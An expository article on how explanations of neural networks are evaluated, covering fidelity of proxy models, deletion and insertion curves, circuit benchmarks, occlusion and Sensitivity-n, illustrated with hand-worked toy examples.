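# Evaluating explanations of neural networks: fidelity to the model, agreement with direct measurements, detection of planted biases, and usefulness to people

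## Kinds of explanation and the four ways of testing them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers that no programmer chose. Neural networks label medical images, screen mortgage applications and write text, and people who build them or are affected by the results often want to know why a network produced a particular output. Researchers have developed many *explanation methods*, procedures that take a trained network, and usually one input, and return an account of what the network does or why. Checking such an account is difficult because usually nobody knows the true one. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) sorted the checks then in use into four families, each based on a different view of what makes an explanation good.

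### The complete explanation that nobody can use

An image classifier takes in the brightness values of an image's pixels as a list of numbers and outputs a score for each label. A language model takes in numbers that stand for pieces of text and outputs scores that rank the possible next pieces. Both compute these scores through layers of simple units. A typical unit multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the products, and applies a fixed rule to the sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. The weights are the network's parameters, and training sets them through many small adjustments that reduce the error on example data. The numbers the units produce along the way, which change with every input, are the network's *activations*.

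Anyone who has a network's parameters can write out every multiplication it performs. This is a perfectly complete explanation of the network, as Gilpin and colleagues point out, but it doesn't help anyone understand why the network gave a particular answer. ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million parameters and performs about ten billion operations to label one picture. A person doing one operation a second would need just over 300 years, and would then know that "fireboat" got the highest score but not whether that was because of the boat or the water.

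Size is not the only obstacle to reading a network like a computer program. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes two others. A single neuron often contributes to several features, in ways that depend on context. A large weight can also join two components that are never active together on real data, which suggests a function that the weight does not have. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputes the first point. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron responses have one main function. He presents this as a working hypothesis. If it holds up, the vocabulary for describing networks will be much better, but explaining one output to a user will still require choosing which few neurons to mention.

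Two leading teams no longer treat fully reverse-engineering a network as their main goal. Google DeepMind's interpretability group turned away from this ambition during 2025, as Neel Nanda and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, and Lindsey (2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

Any explanation that people can use leaves nearly everything out. Gilpin and colleagues treat this as a trade-off between *interpretability* and *completeness*. Interpretability means describing a system's internals in terms simple and meaningful enough for a person to understand. Completeness means describing its operation accurately, and an explanation is more complete when it lets someone anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. The full list of parameters is at the complete end of the scale. A one-line summary such as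 "pictures of boats on water score high for fireboat" is near the interpretable end, and anyone who relies on it will wrongly expect a picture of a ferry to score high for fireboat.

The survey cites Herman, who argued in 2017 that people who grade explanations are strongly biased towards simple ones, so researchers who rely on those grades may build persuasive systems rather than transparent ones. Gilpin and colleagues call it unethical to offer a simplified description in order to raise trust when users cannot understand its limitations. They propose letting users ask for more detailed but less readable explanations, and judging a method on its whole trade-off curve, from its most interpretable explanations to its most complete.

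### What an explanation can consist of

The most literal way to simplify a network is to build a *proxy model*, a simpler model that behaves like it. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, does this for one input at a time. It makes many altered copies of the input (such as a sentence with some words deleted or a photograph with some patches blanked out), runs the network on all of them, and fits a linear formula to the results. Each word or patch gets a weight, and the weights of the parts still present in a copy add up to roughly the network's score for it. The formula holds only for inputs close to the original. DeepRED turns a whole network into a decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions. Its trees can follow the network closely, but they can also grow very large and take a lot of time and memory to build, so there is still a trade-off between fidelity and simplicity.

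An *attribution map*, also called a saliency map, is a list of scores, one for each pixel or word, for how much that part of the input mattered to the output. It does not compute outputs itself. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution for a network F and an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) as a vector (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to the prediction F(x), relative to a reference input x′. The reference input is neutral, often a black image, and represents the absence of any features.

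The definition doesn't specify what "contribution" means, and methods measure it differently. *Occlusion* covers one part of the input at a time and records how much the output changes. Gradient methods compute how fast the output would change if a pixel changed very slightly. The two can disagree completely. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-input network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map assigns x no contribution, but setting x back to 0, as occlusion would, lowers the output from 1 to 0.

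Some methods describe parts of the network's interior instead. Network dissection measures how well a single unit's activation picks out a labelled visual concept, such as a texture or an object. Other methods describe a *direction*, which is a weighted combination of many units. Concept activation vectors are directions that researchers fit to a concept they have already chosen. Sparse autoencoders learn a dictionary of directions from the activations, and someone then has to work out what each one represents.

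A *circuit* is a small set of components and connections that together carry out one behaviour. In the standard example, the small language model GPT-2 is given a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and usually completes it with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) traced this behaviour to a set of attention heads, which are components that move information from one position in the text to another. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others, the S-inhibition heads, pass that information to a group of "name mover" heads, which then attend less to "John" and copy the remaining name to the output.

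Explanations can also be plain text. Some networks learn from human-written examples to add a "because" sentence to their answers. Language models often write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps before the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats this as a form of explanation, alongside highlighted words and free-text reasons. A newer method is the *natural-language autoencoder*, introduced at Anthropic by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It pairs a model that turns an activation into a passage of text with one that rebuilds the activation from that text alone. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, English replaces the sparse autoencoder's dictionary. The training objective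 rewards accurate rebuilding but does not require the text to be readable or true.

### The four tests

*Completeness compared to the original model* is the simplest of the four families in the 2018 survey, and it suits proxy models. Researchers measure how often or how closely the proxy's outputs agree with the network's. For LIME, they compare outputs on inputs near the one being explained, and they can weigh agreement against the length of the formula, so a proxy that matches the network using three words is better than one that uses thirty. This agreement is now usually called *fidelity*, which means how closely an explanation reproduces or predicts the network's behaviour.

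An attribution map has no outputs to compare, so testers use *completeness as measured on a substitute task*. They choose something else that the explanation should get right and judge the explanation by that. For maps of sensitive regions, the survey's example is an experiment by Ancona and colleagues, who covered each portion of an image in turn and measured how much the network's output changed. They then checked whether maps from various faster methods correlated with these slow but direct measurements.

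The third family of tests measures the *ability to detect models with biases*. Experimenters plant a bias in a model and check whether the explanation reveals it. The test of concept activation vectors used several versions of one network, trained on pictures with the class name printed over them. The printed name was more reliable in some training sets than in others, so some networks learned to depend on the text and others on the image. The experimenters used performance on separate test pictures to determine which each network depended on. A good explanation method should find that the "text" direction has a strong role in the networks that depend on text and a weak role in the others.

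*Human evaluation* covers several kinds of test. People can rate how reasonable an explanation is, meaning how well it matches what they expected, and researchers can compare a network's attention with records of where humans look. People can also use an explanation to predict the network's output or to spot a bias. In those cases a person performs one of the other three tests, and the score depends on what that person can get out of the explanation.

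Gilpin and colleagues match tests to explanations according to what each explanation describes. An explanation of a network's *processing* is like a program's execution trace, and an explanation of its *representation* is like a description of the program's data structures. Their third category is networks designed to produce their own explanations.

| What the explanation concerns | Examples | Suggested tests |
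|---|---|---|
| Processing: why this input leads to that output | Proxy models, attribution maps | Completeness compared to the model; completeness on a substitute task |
| Representation: what information the network contains | Roles of layers, units and concept directions | Completeness on a substitute task; detection of biases |
| Explanation-producing networks | Attention weights, generated text | Human evaluation; detection of biases |

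Later kinds of explanation fit this table badly. A circuit is made of internal parts but explains processing, and Wang and colleagues compared theirs with the full model, much as one would test a proxy. A natural-language autoencoder produces text, but the text describes representation, and the basic score is how well a second model reconstructs the activation from that text.

The number of tests has also grown rapidly. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) found 362 relevant publications on automatic metrics, not counting studies with human subjects, and merged the metrics into 41 groups. Their scheme is better for choosing a metric, but the older, coarser scheme is better for arguing about what the metrics are for, because each of its families reflects a different view of a good explanation: that it reproduces the model, matches a measurement, exposes a bias, or is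 useful to a person.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged the field to distinguish between how convincing an explanation looks to people (*plausibility*) and how accurately it reflects what drives the network's output (*faithfulness*). The phrase "does something for a person" obscures this distinction.

An explanation can be faithful to the model without seeming plausible to people, and vice versa. Suppose a classifier separates sick from healthy patients by reading patient information in the background of the scan. An attribution map that highlights the background would look wrong to a radiologist, even though it correctly shows what the classifier uses. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) uses this case to argue for scoring the two properties separately. Conversely, a text generator trained on human-written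 explanations will produce reasons that sound human but may have nothing to do with the network. Jacovi and Goldberg think this second kind of error may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads a plausible explanation, and takes it for the model's real reasoning.

If a map highlights something absurd, the network may be relying on it or the explanation method may have failed, and the map looks the same either way. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want human judgement kept out of all tests of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need one. That seems right for an ordinary network, but less clearly right when experimenters have built in the dependence themselves, because they then know part of the answer. The bias tests use this knowledge to check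 explanations.

Better performance by users does not establish that an explanation is faithful to the model either. In an example they admit is extreme, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions that come with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights explain how the model reached its predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, since an approximation loses information by definition. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs.

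An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the network reaches its output, whether or not that output is correct. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish the features that determine the correct label from those that influence the model's prediction, and count only the latter as the truth for an explanation of the model. They also warn that an explanation can reproduce a model's output without correctly describing how the model reached it. Fidelity scores are meant to measure faithfulness, but papers often use the two words as synonyms, which makes it seem that the scores measure faithfulness by definition.

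### Other meanings of "completeness"

The word "completeness" has at least two further technical meanings, and neither is the one in the 2018 survey.

For attribution maps it is a rule of bookkeeping. Sundararajan and colleagues call an attribution complete when the scores add up to the change in output between the reference input and the actual one:

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = F(x) − F(x′)

Their own method, integrated gradients, satisfies this rule. It adds up each feature's gradients along the straight line from x′ to x, then multiplies each total by the change in that feature. But the rule allows many different sets of scores. Take the function min(x₁, x₂), whose output rises from 0 at the reference input (0, 0) to 1 at the actual input (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, which is the smaller value all along the line. The Shapley–Shubik method switches the features on one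 at a time, in every possible order, and averages the effects, which gives each feature one half. Both sets of scores add up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one over the other seems somewhat subjective.

For circuits, completeness means that the account leaves out no component the model uses. *Interpretability in the Wild* illustrates the problem with a model that contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, running side by side, where either is enough to produce the right answer. An account that lists only C₁ performs as well as the whole model. It has still missed half the machinery. To catch this, the experimenters disable the same set of components K in the circuit C and in the full model M, and compare how well each then does the task. With F for average performance, the quantity

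|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should stay small for every choice of K within the circuit. If K is all of C₁, nothing remains of the account while the real model carries on with C₂, and the gap is large. The number of possible sets grows exponentially with the size of the circuit, so in practice researchers sample them. Confusingly, the same paper uses "faithfulness" for plain agreement in performance between circuit and model, which is fidelity in the sense given above.

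Real networks are too big for anyone to follow these tests through with pencil and paper. A function of three inputs is not:

f(a, b, c) = max(a, b) + 0.5c

For the input (1, 0.9, 1), the larger of a and b is 1 and half of c is 0.5, so f = 1.5. Removing a feature means setting it to 0. A reader can work every test on this toy model by hand.

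## The view that an explanation must reproduce the model

Suppose an explanation of this toy model implies that removing b would leave the output unchanged. Anyone can check this by setting b to 0 and running the model again. The output is still 1.5, so the explanation passes. This kind of test is the best argument for the view that an explanation must reproduce the model. It compares the explanation with the network's own outputs, so nobody has to decide whether the model ought to depend on b, and a computer can run the test on any input, including unlabelled ones.

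When Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced two widely used fidelity tests in *RISE* (2018), the usual way to grade an attribution map was to compare it with a box that a person had drawn around the object. They objected that this method penalizes a map for correctly showing that the network relies on the background.

If an explanation implies that the network's output will fall and the output rises, the explanation is wrong about that network, however sensible it looked. A successful prediction is weaker evidence that the explanation is right, and its strength depends a great deal on which inputs the tester tries.

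### Proxy models

For a proxy model, the tester runs the proxy and the network on the same inputs and counts the matches:

fidelity = (number of inputs on which proxy and network agree) / (number of inputs tested)

*Global fidelity* is an explanation's agreement with the network across all the inputs the network normally handles. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019) presents a way to train deep networks so that small decision trees can imitate them, and reports average agreement of 89%. It calls 100% undesirable because a network that a small tree could copy perfectly would have no advantage over the tree.

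The tester scores the proxy against the network's answers, not the true ones, so a good proxy copies the network's mistakes. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), a neural network for prostate cancer data had an F1 score of only 0.723 against the real labels. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.) The decision tree that imitated this network scored higher, at 0.842, against the network's outputs.

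A proxy can imitate a network closely and still miss the small part of its behavior that makes it worth using. On regression tasks, *Faithful to What?* (2025) found linear proxies that followed a network closely but predicted the real data less accurately than the network did. Some were also less accurate than a linear model trained directly on the data.

Raw agreement can also look impressive when the proxy contains no information at all. Suppose a network that screens payments for fraud outputs "no" on 95% of inputs. A proxy that always outputs "no" has 95% fidelity, and nothing could be simpler to understand. The remedy is to compare every proxy with this constant one:

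skill = 1 − (proxy's disagreement with the network) / (constant proxy's disagreement with the network)

The always-"no" proxy has a skill of 0. A proxy with 97% fidelity disagrees with the model on 3% of inputs, compared with 5% for the always-"no" proxy, so its skill is 1 − 0.03/0.05 = 0.4. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, defines a version for models that output probabilities, which measures disagreement as the average squared difference between the proxy's and the model's probabilities. Another remedy, which Dembinsky and colleagues list for unbalanced data, is to compute fidelity separately for each class. The always-"no" proxy then gets 100% on the "no" class and 0% on the "yes" class.

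Even a balanced score depends on how hard the test inputs are. *AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) explains a vision transformer, a common type of image classifier, with one scorecard per class. It divides an image into recurring components, such as rows of windows, wheels and yellow panels for a school bus. Each component that covers enough of the image adds a fixed number of points, and the image passes if the total is high enough. One photograph of a school bus scores 14 points, where 5 are enough to pass, while an ambulance scores 2, for its wheels.

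Across twenty randomly chosen classes, the cards agree with the network 98.4% of the time, with equal weight on the images the network accepts and those it rejects. Without equal weighting, a card that rejected everything would have scored about 98% on beagles, because the network accepted only 64 of roughly 4,000 test images. But most of the rejected images were easy, because a random photograph looks nothing like a beagle. When Tredowicz and colleagues tested against the five classes closest to the target in the network's final layer, fidelity fell to 67% for beagles and 85% for school buses, compared with 50% for guessing. The method may describe well what separates a beagle from a teapot, but it describes poorly what separates a beagle from similar dogs.

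### LIME and the size of the neighbourhood

LIME avoids the problem of copying a whole network. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, require only that the proxy be accurate near the input it explains. For a network f and an input x, LIME looks through a family of simple models for the model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity and L is the proxy's error near x:

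L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over altered copies z of the input, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros marking which words or patches remain in each copy. The factor πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original, and σ controls how fast it shrinks. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues set the penalty to zero for formulas with up to K words and to infinity for longer ones, which forbids them. Some such limit is necessary because a decision tree with a branch for every copy would match the model on all of them without explaining anything.

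The toy model has only eight such copies, since each of its three features is either present or absent. If all eight count equally, the best linear formula is

g = 0.225 + 0.55a′ + 0.45b′ + 0.5c′

This formula is off by 0.225 on every copy. Now make σ small, so that copies with one feature missing far outweigh copies with two or three missing. The best formula approaches

g = 0.9 + 0.1a′ + 0b′ + 0.5c′

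The second formula is exact on six of the eight copies and wrong by 0.9 on the two where both a and b are missing. The most important feature is a in the first formula and c in the second. The second is clearly the better description of what happens near the input. But if the test counts all eight copies equally, the second formula's skill against a constant is only 0.15, compared with 0.79 for the first, because squaring gives one large error more weight than several small ones. A fidelity score therefore means little unless the tester states which inputs it covers.

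Choosing a very small σ is risky because LIME's proxy can degenerate as σ approaches zero, as Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) found in *S-LIME*. Even the nearest altered copy lacks a whole word or patch, so the weights of all the copies approach zero and the proxy has almost nothing to fit.

Burger measured how much the region matters with a small neural network that separates two interlocking crescents of points. Burger fitted a proxy around each of 50 points where the network's output was almost evenly split between the two classes. The mean skill was 0.742 over the whole neighbourhood, but only 0.258 within a distance of 0.3 from the explained point. The overall error is a weighted average of the errors in each region, and with the noise Burger used, only about 4% of the sampled points fall that close to the centre, so a bad fit there hardly affects the total. A simple proxy fits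 worst on the boundary between the classes, where Burger chose the points, but borderline decisions are also the ones people are likely to want explained.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a network may be too irregular for any linear formula, even close to the input. They suggested estimating the fit on the altered copies and showing it to the user. This would have been a useful warning in *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (2020), where a LIME-style proxy accounted for only 21.7% of the variation in an image classifier's probabilities. Reporting the fit would not repair a proxy whose features cannot express what the model responds to. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a rule that no list of present and absent patches can express.

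The altered copies may also be inputs that could never occur. In Burger's tests on US census records, about 73% of the points made by adding random noise broke a physical constraint, for instance by having a negative capital gain. Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, object to LIME for this reason. They accept that such points can show how a model behaves across all possible inputs, but think most users want to know how it behaves on the data it was built for.

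A proxy can predict a model's output well and still misstate how much each feature contributes. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, used models that are sums of separate terms, so they could calculate each term's true contribution. They compared how accurately explanation methods predicted the output with how accurately they recovered the contributions. Across seven combinations of data and model, the rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.2 to 1. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found a similar problem when researchers study an open language model as a stand-in for a closed one. Two models' predictions can match even when the parts of the input that mattered differ.

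### Deletion and insertion curves

An attribution map implies that removing the highest-scoring parts of the input should change the network's output a lot, even though the map itself computes no outputs. Petsiuk and colleagues based two tests on this implication.

The *deletion* test starts from the intact image. A program records the network's probability for the predicted class, blacks out a batch of the highest-scoring pixels, and runs the network again. It continues down the ranking until the whole image is black, then plots the probability against the fraction of pixels removed. The score is the area under this curve. A low score is good, because it means that the output fell quickly. The *insertion* test starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order, and there a high score is good. (Black and blur are only two of the possible replacement values,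 and the choice affects the scores.)

Petsiuk and colleagues used the tests to support their explanation method, RISE. It runs the network on thousands of randomly masked copies of an image and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that leave the class probability high. On the classifier ResNet50, RISE did better than LIME on both tests, with scores of 0.108 versus 0.122 on deletion and 0.727 versus 0.694 on insertion.

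The two tests need not agree, as the toy model shows. The wide-neighbourhood formula above ranks the features a, c, b, and the narrow one ranks them c, a, b. With three features, each removal is a step of one third along the horizontal axis. The trapezoid rule averages the outputs at the two ends of each step, multiplies by the width of the step, and adds up the results. For the deletion curve of the ranking a, c, b, the outputs are 1.5, 1.4, 0.9 and 0, which gives

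⅓ × [(1.5 + 1.4)/2 + (1.4 + 0.9)/2 + (0.9 + 0)/2] = 1.017

| Ranking | Outputs during deletion | Deletion score (lower is better) | Outputs during insertion | Insertion score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, c, b | 1.5, 1.4, 0.9, 0 | 1.017 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.083 |
| c, a, b | 1.5, 1, 0.9, 0 | 0.883 | 0, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 0.917 |

Deletion favours the ranking c, a, b and insertion favours a, c, b, because b can substitute for a. While b is present, removing a lowers the output by only 0.1, so a appears minor under deletion. Insertion starts with no features present, so adding a first raises the output by 1. Removing or adding c changes the output by 0.5. Of the six possible rankings, a, c, b has the best insertion score and the second-worst deletion score.

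The same split appears with real classifiers. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), RISE has the best insertion score on the ImageNet photographs, 0.50, but its deletion score, where lower is better, is 0.044, about three times the best. DeepLIFT and ε-LRP, which pass credit backwards through the network's layers, tie for the best deletion score, 0.014, but their insertion scores are only 0.28. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) attributes the pattern to the shape of the maps. Concentrated maps do well on deletion, while spread-out maps do well on insertion because they bring in more of the secondary evidence early.

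Some researchers who want a single score have argued for deletion over insertion. Deletion's first steps stay close to a real image, while insertion begins far from one, and *Look at the Variance!* (2021) notes that the first steps have a large influence on both scores. The argument is reasonable, but it also favors its proponents' own methods. The method proposed in *Look at the Variance!* trailed RISE on insertion in all four of the paper's comparisons, and the method in *Making Sense of Dependence* is strongest on deletion.

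Both scores also depend only on the order in which an attribution map ranks the pixels, as Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learn to Rank*. On the toy model, a map that gives a, c and b attributions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 would do as well as one that gives them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, although a reader would interpret the two maps very differently.

Schinagl and colleagues train a second network to produce maps, optimizing it directly for deletion and insertion scores. Sorting pixels is an abrupt operation that ordinary training cannot handle, so they replace it with a smooth approximation. They rank whole regions and keep changing the grid, partly to stop the second network from finding pixel-level shortcuts to a good score. Their maps score better than earlier ones, but because the network was trained on these tests, the higher scores are not independent evidence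 that the maps are right.

### Circuits

Researchers can test a circuit by letting its components run normally, replacing the activations of everything else, and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. In this method, called *activation patching*, the replacements usually come from a run on a contrasting input, such as a sentence about Mary and John in which the other name is the right answer. One reason to prefer this to setting activations to zero is that each replacement is a value the component would take on some input.

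The details used to vary from paper to paper, so results were hard to compare. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set out to fix this with the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Their basic quantity, m, is the gap between the model's score for the correct answer and its score for the answer that goes with the contrasting input. For a circuit C in a network N, they define

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

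where ∅ is the network with every component replaced. Despite its name, this is a fidelity score. Suppose the full network favours the correct answer by 4 points, and the fully replaced one favours the other answer by 2, so that m(∅) = −2. A circuit that favours the correct answer by 2.5 points then has a faithfulness of 4.5/6, or 0.75.

Larger circuits tend to score better, and a "circuit" containing the whole network scores exactly 1. Mueller and colleagues therefore grade a method on the circuits it finds at many sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections up to all of them, and plot faithfulness against size. They compute two scores from this curve. The *circuit performance ratio* is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The *circuit–model distance* is the area between the curve and the line at 1, and zero is best.

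The two areas differ because faithfulness can exceed 1. Networks contain components that make the correct answer less likely, and a circuit that omits them can outperform the full network. If a method's circuits had a faithfulness of 1.5 at every size, its performance ratio would be an excellent 1.5 and its distance a mediocre 0.5. On the names task, one method reached a ratio of 3.20 with the language model Gemma-2. Such circuits are useful for finding what helps a model do a task, but they do not reproduce the model, so distance is the measure to use on the view that an explanation must do so.

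### What the benchmark found

Mueller and colleagues applied these measures to four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They used the names task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. Researchers can submit new methods to a public leaderboard, which scores them on held-out test questions.

Randomly chosen circuits had distances of about 0.7. The best methods had distances of at most 0.03 on the names task for every model, but the best distance on the harder science questions was 0.18. The strongest method overall used integrated gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, which is much faster than patching the connections one by one.

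The fast method was also often better than exact patching, even though it only approximates it. Exact patching had a distance of 0.02 on the names task with GPT-2 but 0.49 with Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues offer two possible reasons. They had to run exact patching on fewer examples, and it measures each connection separately, which may not predict what happens when many are missing at once. Individual effects are also misleading in the toy model. Removing a alone lowers the output by 0.1 and removing b alone doesn't change it, so a method that ranks by individual effects would discard both, and the output would drop by 1.

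A second part of the benchmark tests claims about where a model stores a piece of information. Someone proposes a simple algorithm for the task, such as adding two-digit numbers with a carried one, and names the features of the network's activations that should hold the carry. The tester then swaps those features between two sums, such as 17 + 25, where the carry is 1, and 30 + 47, where it is 0. If the proposal is right, putting the second carry into the first sum should make the model output 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of swaps in which the network's output matches the proposed algorithm's.

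Mueller and colleagues trained a selector to pick the features from publicly available sparse autoencoders that best matched each piece of information. They gave the same kind of selector the raw neurons, the individual numbers in the activations. Averaged across layers, the autoencoder features scored lower than the neurons in all sixteen comparisons. For the answer to an easy science question in Gemma-2, for example, the features scored 70% and the neurons 82%. When each method could use its best layer, the gap was often smaller and occasionally disappeared. Most of the best results came from distributed alignment search, which learns new directions using the proposed algorithm as a guide.

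This is a serious result against sparse autoencoders for locating a known piece of information. It is less informative about their other use, finding features nobody thought to look for, because the tester names the target in advance. The tests also did not support every proposed algorithm. No method found convincing evidence of the carried one in Gemma-2, perhaps because the model does not add by carrying.

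A shared task at the BlackboxNLP 2025 workshop then opened the benchmark to outside teams. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports eight methods for finding circuits, from three teams. One team averaged the scores of several existing methods. Another discarded connections that helped on some samples of the data and hurt on others. Averaging gave the best performance ratios and discarding gave especially good distances, so there was no clear winner. The discarding method also did badly on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, with a distance of 0.45 compared with 0.09 for a simple older method.

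One team improved distributed alignment search, a method for locating information in a model, by adding non-linear steps to its training. With Llama-3.1, the average score for finding where the model represents a city's country rose from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues are wary of this gain because a flexible enough translator between activations and features can learn to compute almost any variable itself, including one that the network does not contain. They want further controls to establish that the variable is in the language model and not only in the translator. A similar doubt applies to the model that rebuilds activations from text in a natural-language autoencoder.

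## The view that an explanation must match a direct measurement

An attribution map describes which parts of an input a network is sensitive to, and is not meant to replace the network. For instance, a map might indicate that the network is sensitive to the pixels around a dog's face but not to the grass. Anyone can check this directly by covering the face, running the network again and measuring how much the output changes. Checking every part of a picture this way is slow, so researchers do it on some inputs and use the results to judge faster methods.

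Claims about the inside of a network often don't describe its output. For example, a unit could be active on pictures of lamps even if the rest of the network ignores it. A fidelity score would be the wrong test of that claim, but measuring the unit's activity on a large set of labelled pictures would settle whether it is true. Direct measurement also gives more detailed feedback. If a proxy agrees with the network 90% of the time, the score shows only that the proxy is sometimes wrong, whereas a direct measurement can identify a specific error, such as an attribution map that overstates the influence of the grass in a picture.

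### Occlusion

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used occlusion to test whether an image classifier was recognising objects or only their surroundings. They covered one part of a photograph with a grey square, ran the network, and recorded the probability it gave to the correct class. They repeated this with the square in different positions until it had covered every part of the photograph. The recorded probabilities form a map, with low values where the square hid something the network relied on.

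In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. In a photograph of a car, lettering on the car produced the strongest activity in the network's fifth layer, but covering a wheel hurt the classification most. Someone who explained the label by the strongest activity would have pointed to the lettering instead of the wheel.

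The network took images of 224 by 224 pixels. A 32-by-32-pixel square that moves 8 pixels at a time has 25 positions in each direction, so the map takes 625 runs of the network. Covering one pixel at a time would take 50,176 runs, and covering every pair of pixels would take about 1.26 billion. A gradient map needs one forward pass and one backward pass, regardless of image size.

The measurement also depends on the size of the square. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, covered the same photograph with patches of several sizes, and only the larger patches gave a map that concentrated on the main subject. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method involves choices of this kind, such as what to put in place of a missing feature,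 and that researchers should report them along with the map. (A photograph with a grey square on it is also an unnatural input, which is a separate problem.)

### Sensitivity-n

The survey by Gilpin and colleagues says that Ancona and colleagues used occlusion as the ground truth in their experiment. The experiment was a little more complicated, because they found that an occlusion map could itself miss things. They compared two maps of a handwritten zero. Integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle, but occlusion, which removed one pixel at a time, did not. They then deleted pixels in the order each map ranked them. Following the occlusion ranking changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 deletions, following the integrated gradients ranking had changed it more. They suggest that no single pixel in the middle matters much, but that many of them together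 do.

They therefore measured the effect of removing sets of features of different sizes. Write Rᵢ for the attribution of feature i and S(x) for the network's output. A map satisfies *Sensitivity-n* if, for every set T of n features,

sum of Rᵢ over the features in T = S(x) − S(x with T removed)

When n = 1, the equation is the definition of occlusion, so an occlusion map always passes. When n equals the number of features, the equation is the property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. For sizes in between, real maps don't satisfy the equation exactly, so the tester draws many sets of size n and computes the correlation between the two sides. The correlation is 1 if the two sides rise and fall exactly in step and −1 if they move in opposite directions.

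In the toy model f = max(a, b) + 0.5c, with the input (1, 0.9, 1), occlusion gives attributions of 0.1 to a, 0 to b and 0.5 to c.

| Features removed | Sum of their attributions | Measured drop in output |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| b | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a and b | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| a and c | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| b and c | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For single features the correlation is 1. For pairs, the sums average 0.4 and the drops average 0.7. Multiplying each pair's two deviations from these averages and adding up the products gives −0.13. The squared deviations add up to 0.14 on each side, so the correlation is −0.13/0.14, or about −0.93. Occlusion gets two of the three pairs exactly right. It fails on a and b, the pair that can stand in for each other. (With only three pairs, one bad error is enough to turn the correlation negative.)

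A different map, which gives a, b and c the values 0.55, 0.45 and 0.05, would pass the test for pairs because each pair's values add up to exactly the measured drop. But its correlation for single features is −0.93. No list of three numbers can satisfy the equation for both single features and pairs, because it can't represent the fact that a and b are substitutes. More generally, Ancona and colleagues proved that the methods they studied satisfy Sensitivity-n at every n only if the network behaves linearly on the task, in which case the methods all give the same map. Shapley values are one compromise, since they average over removals of every size.

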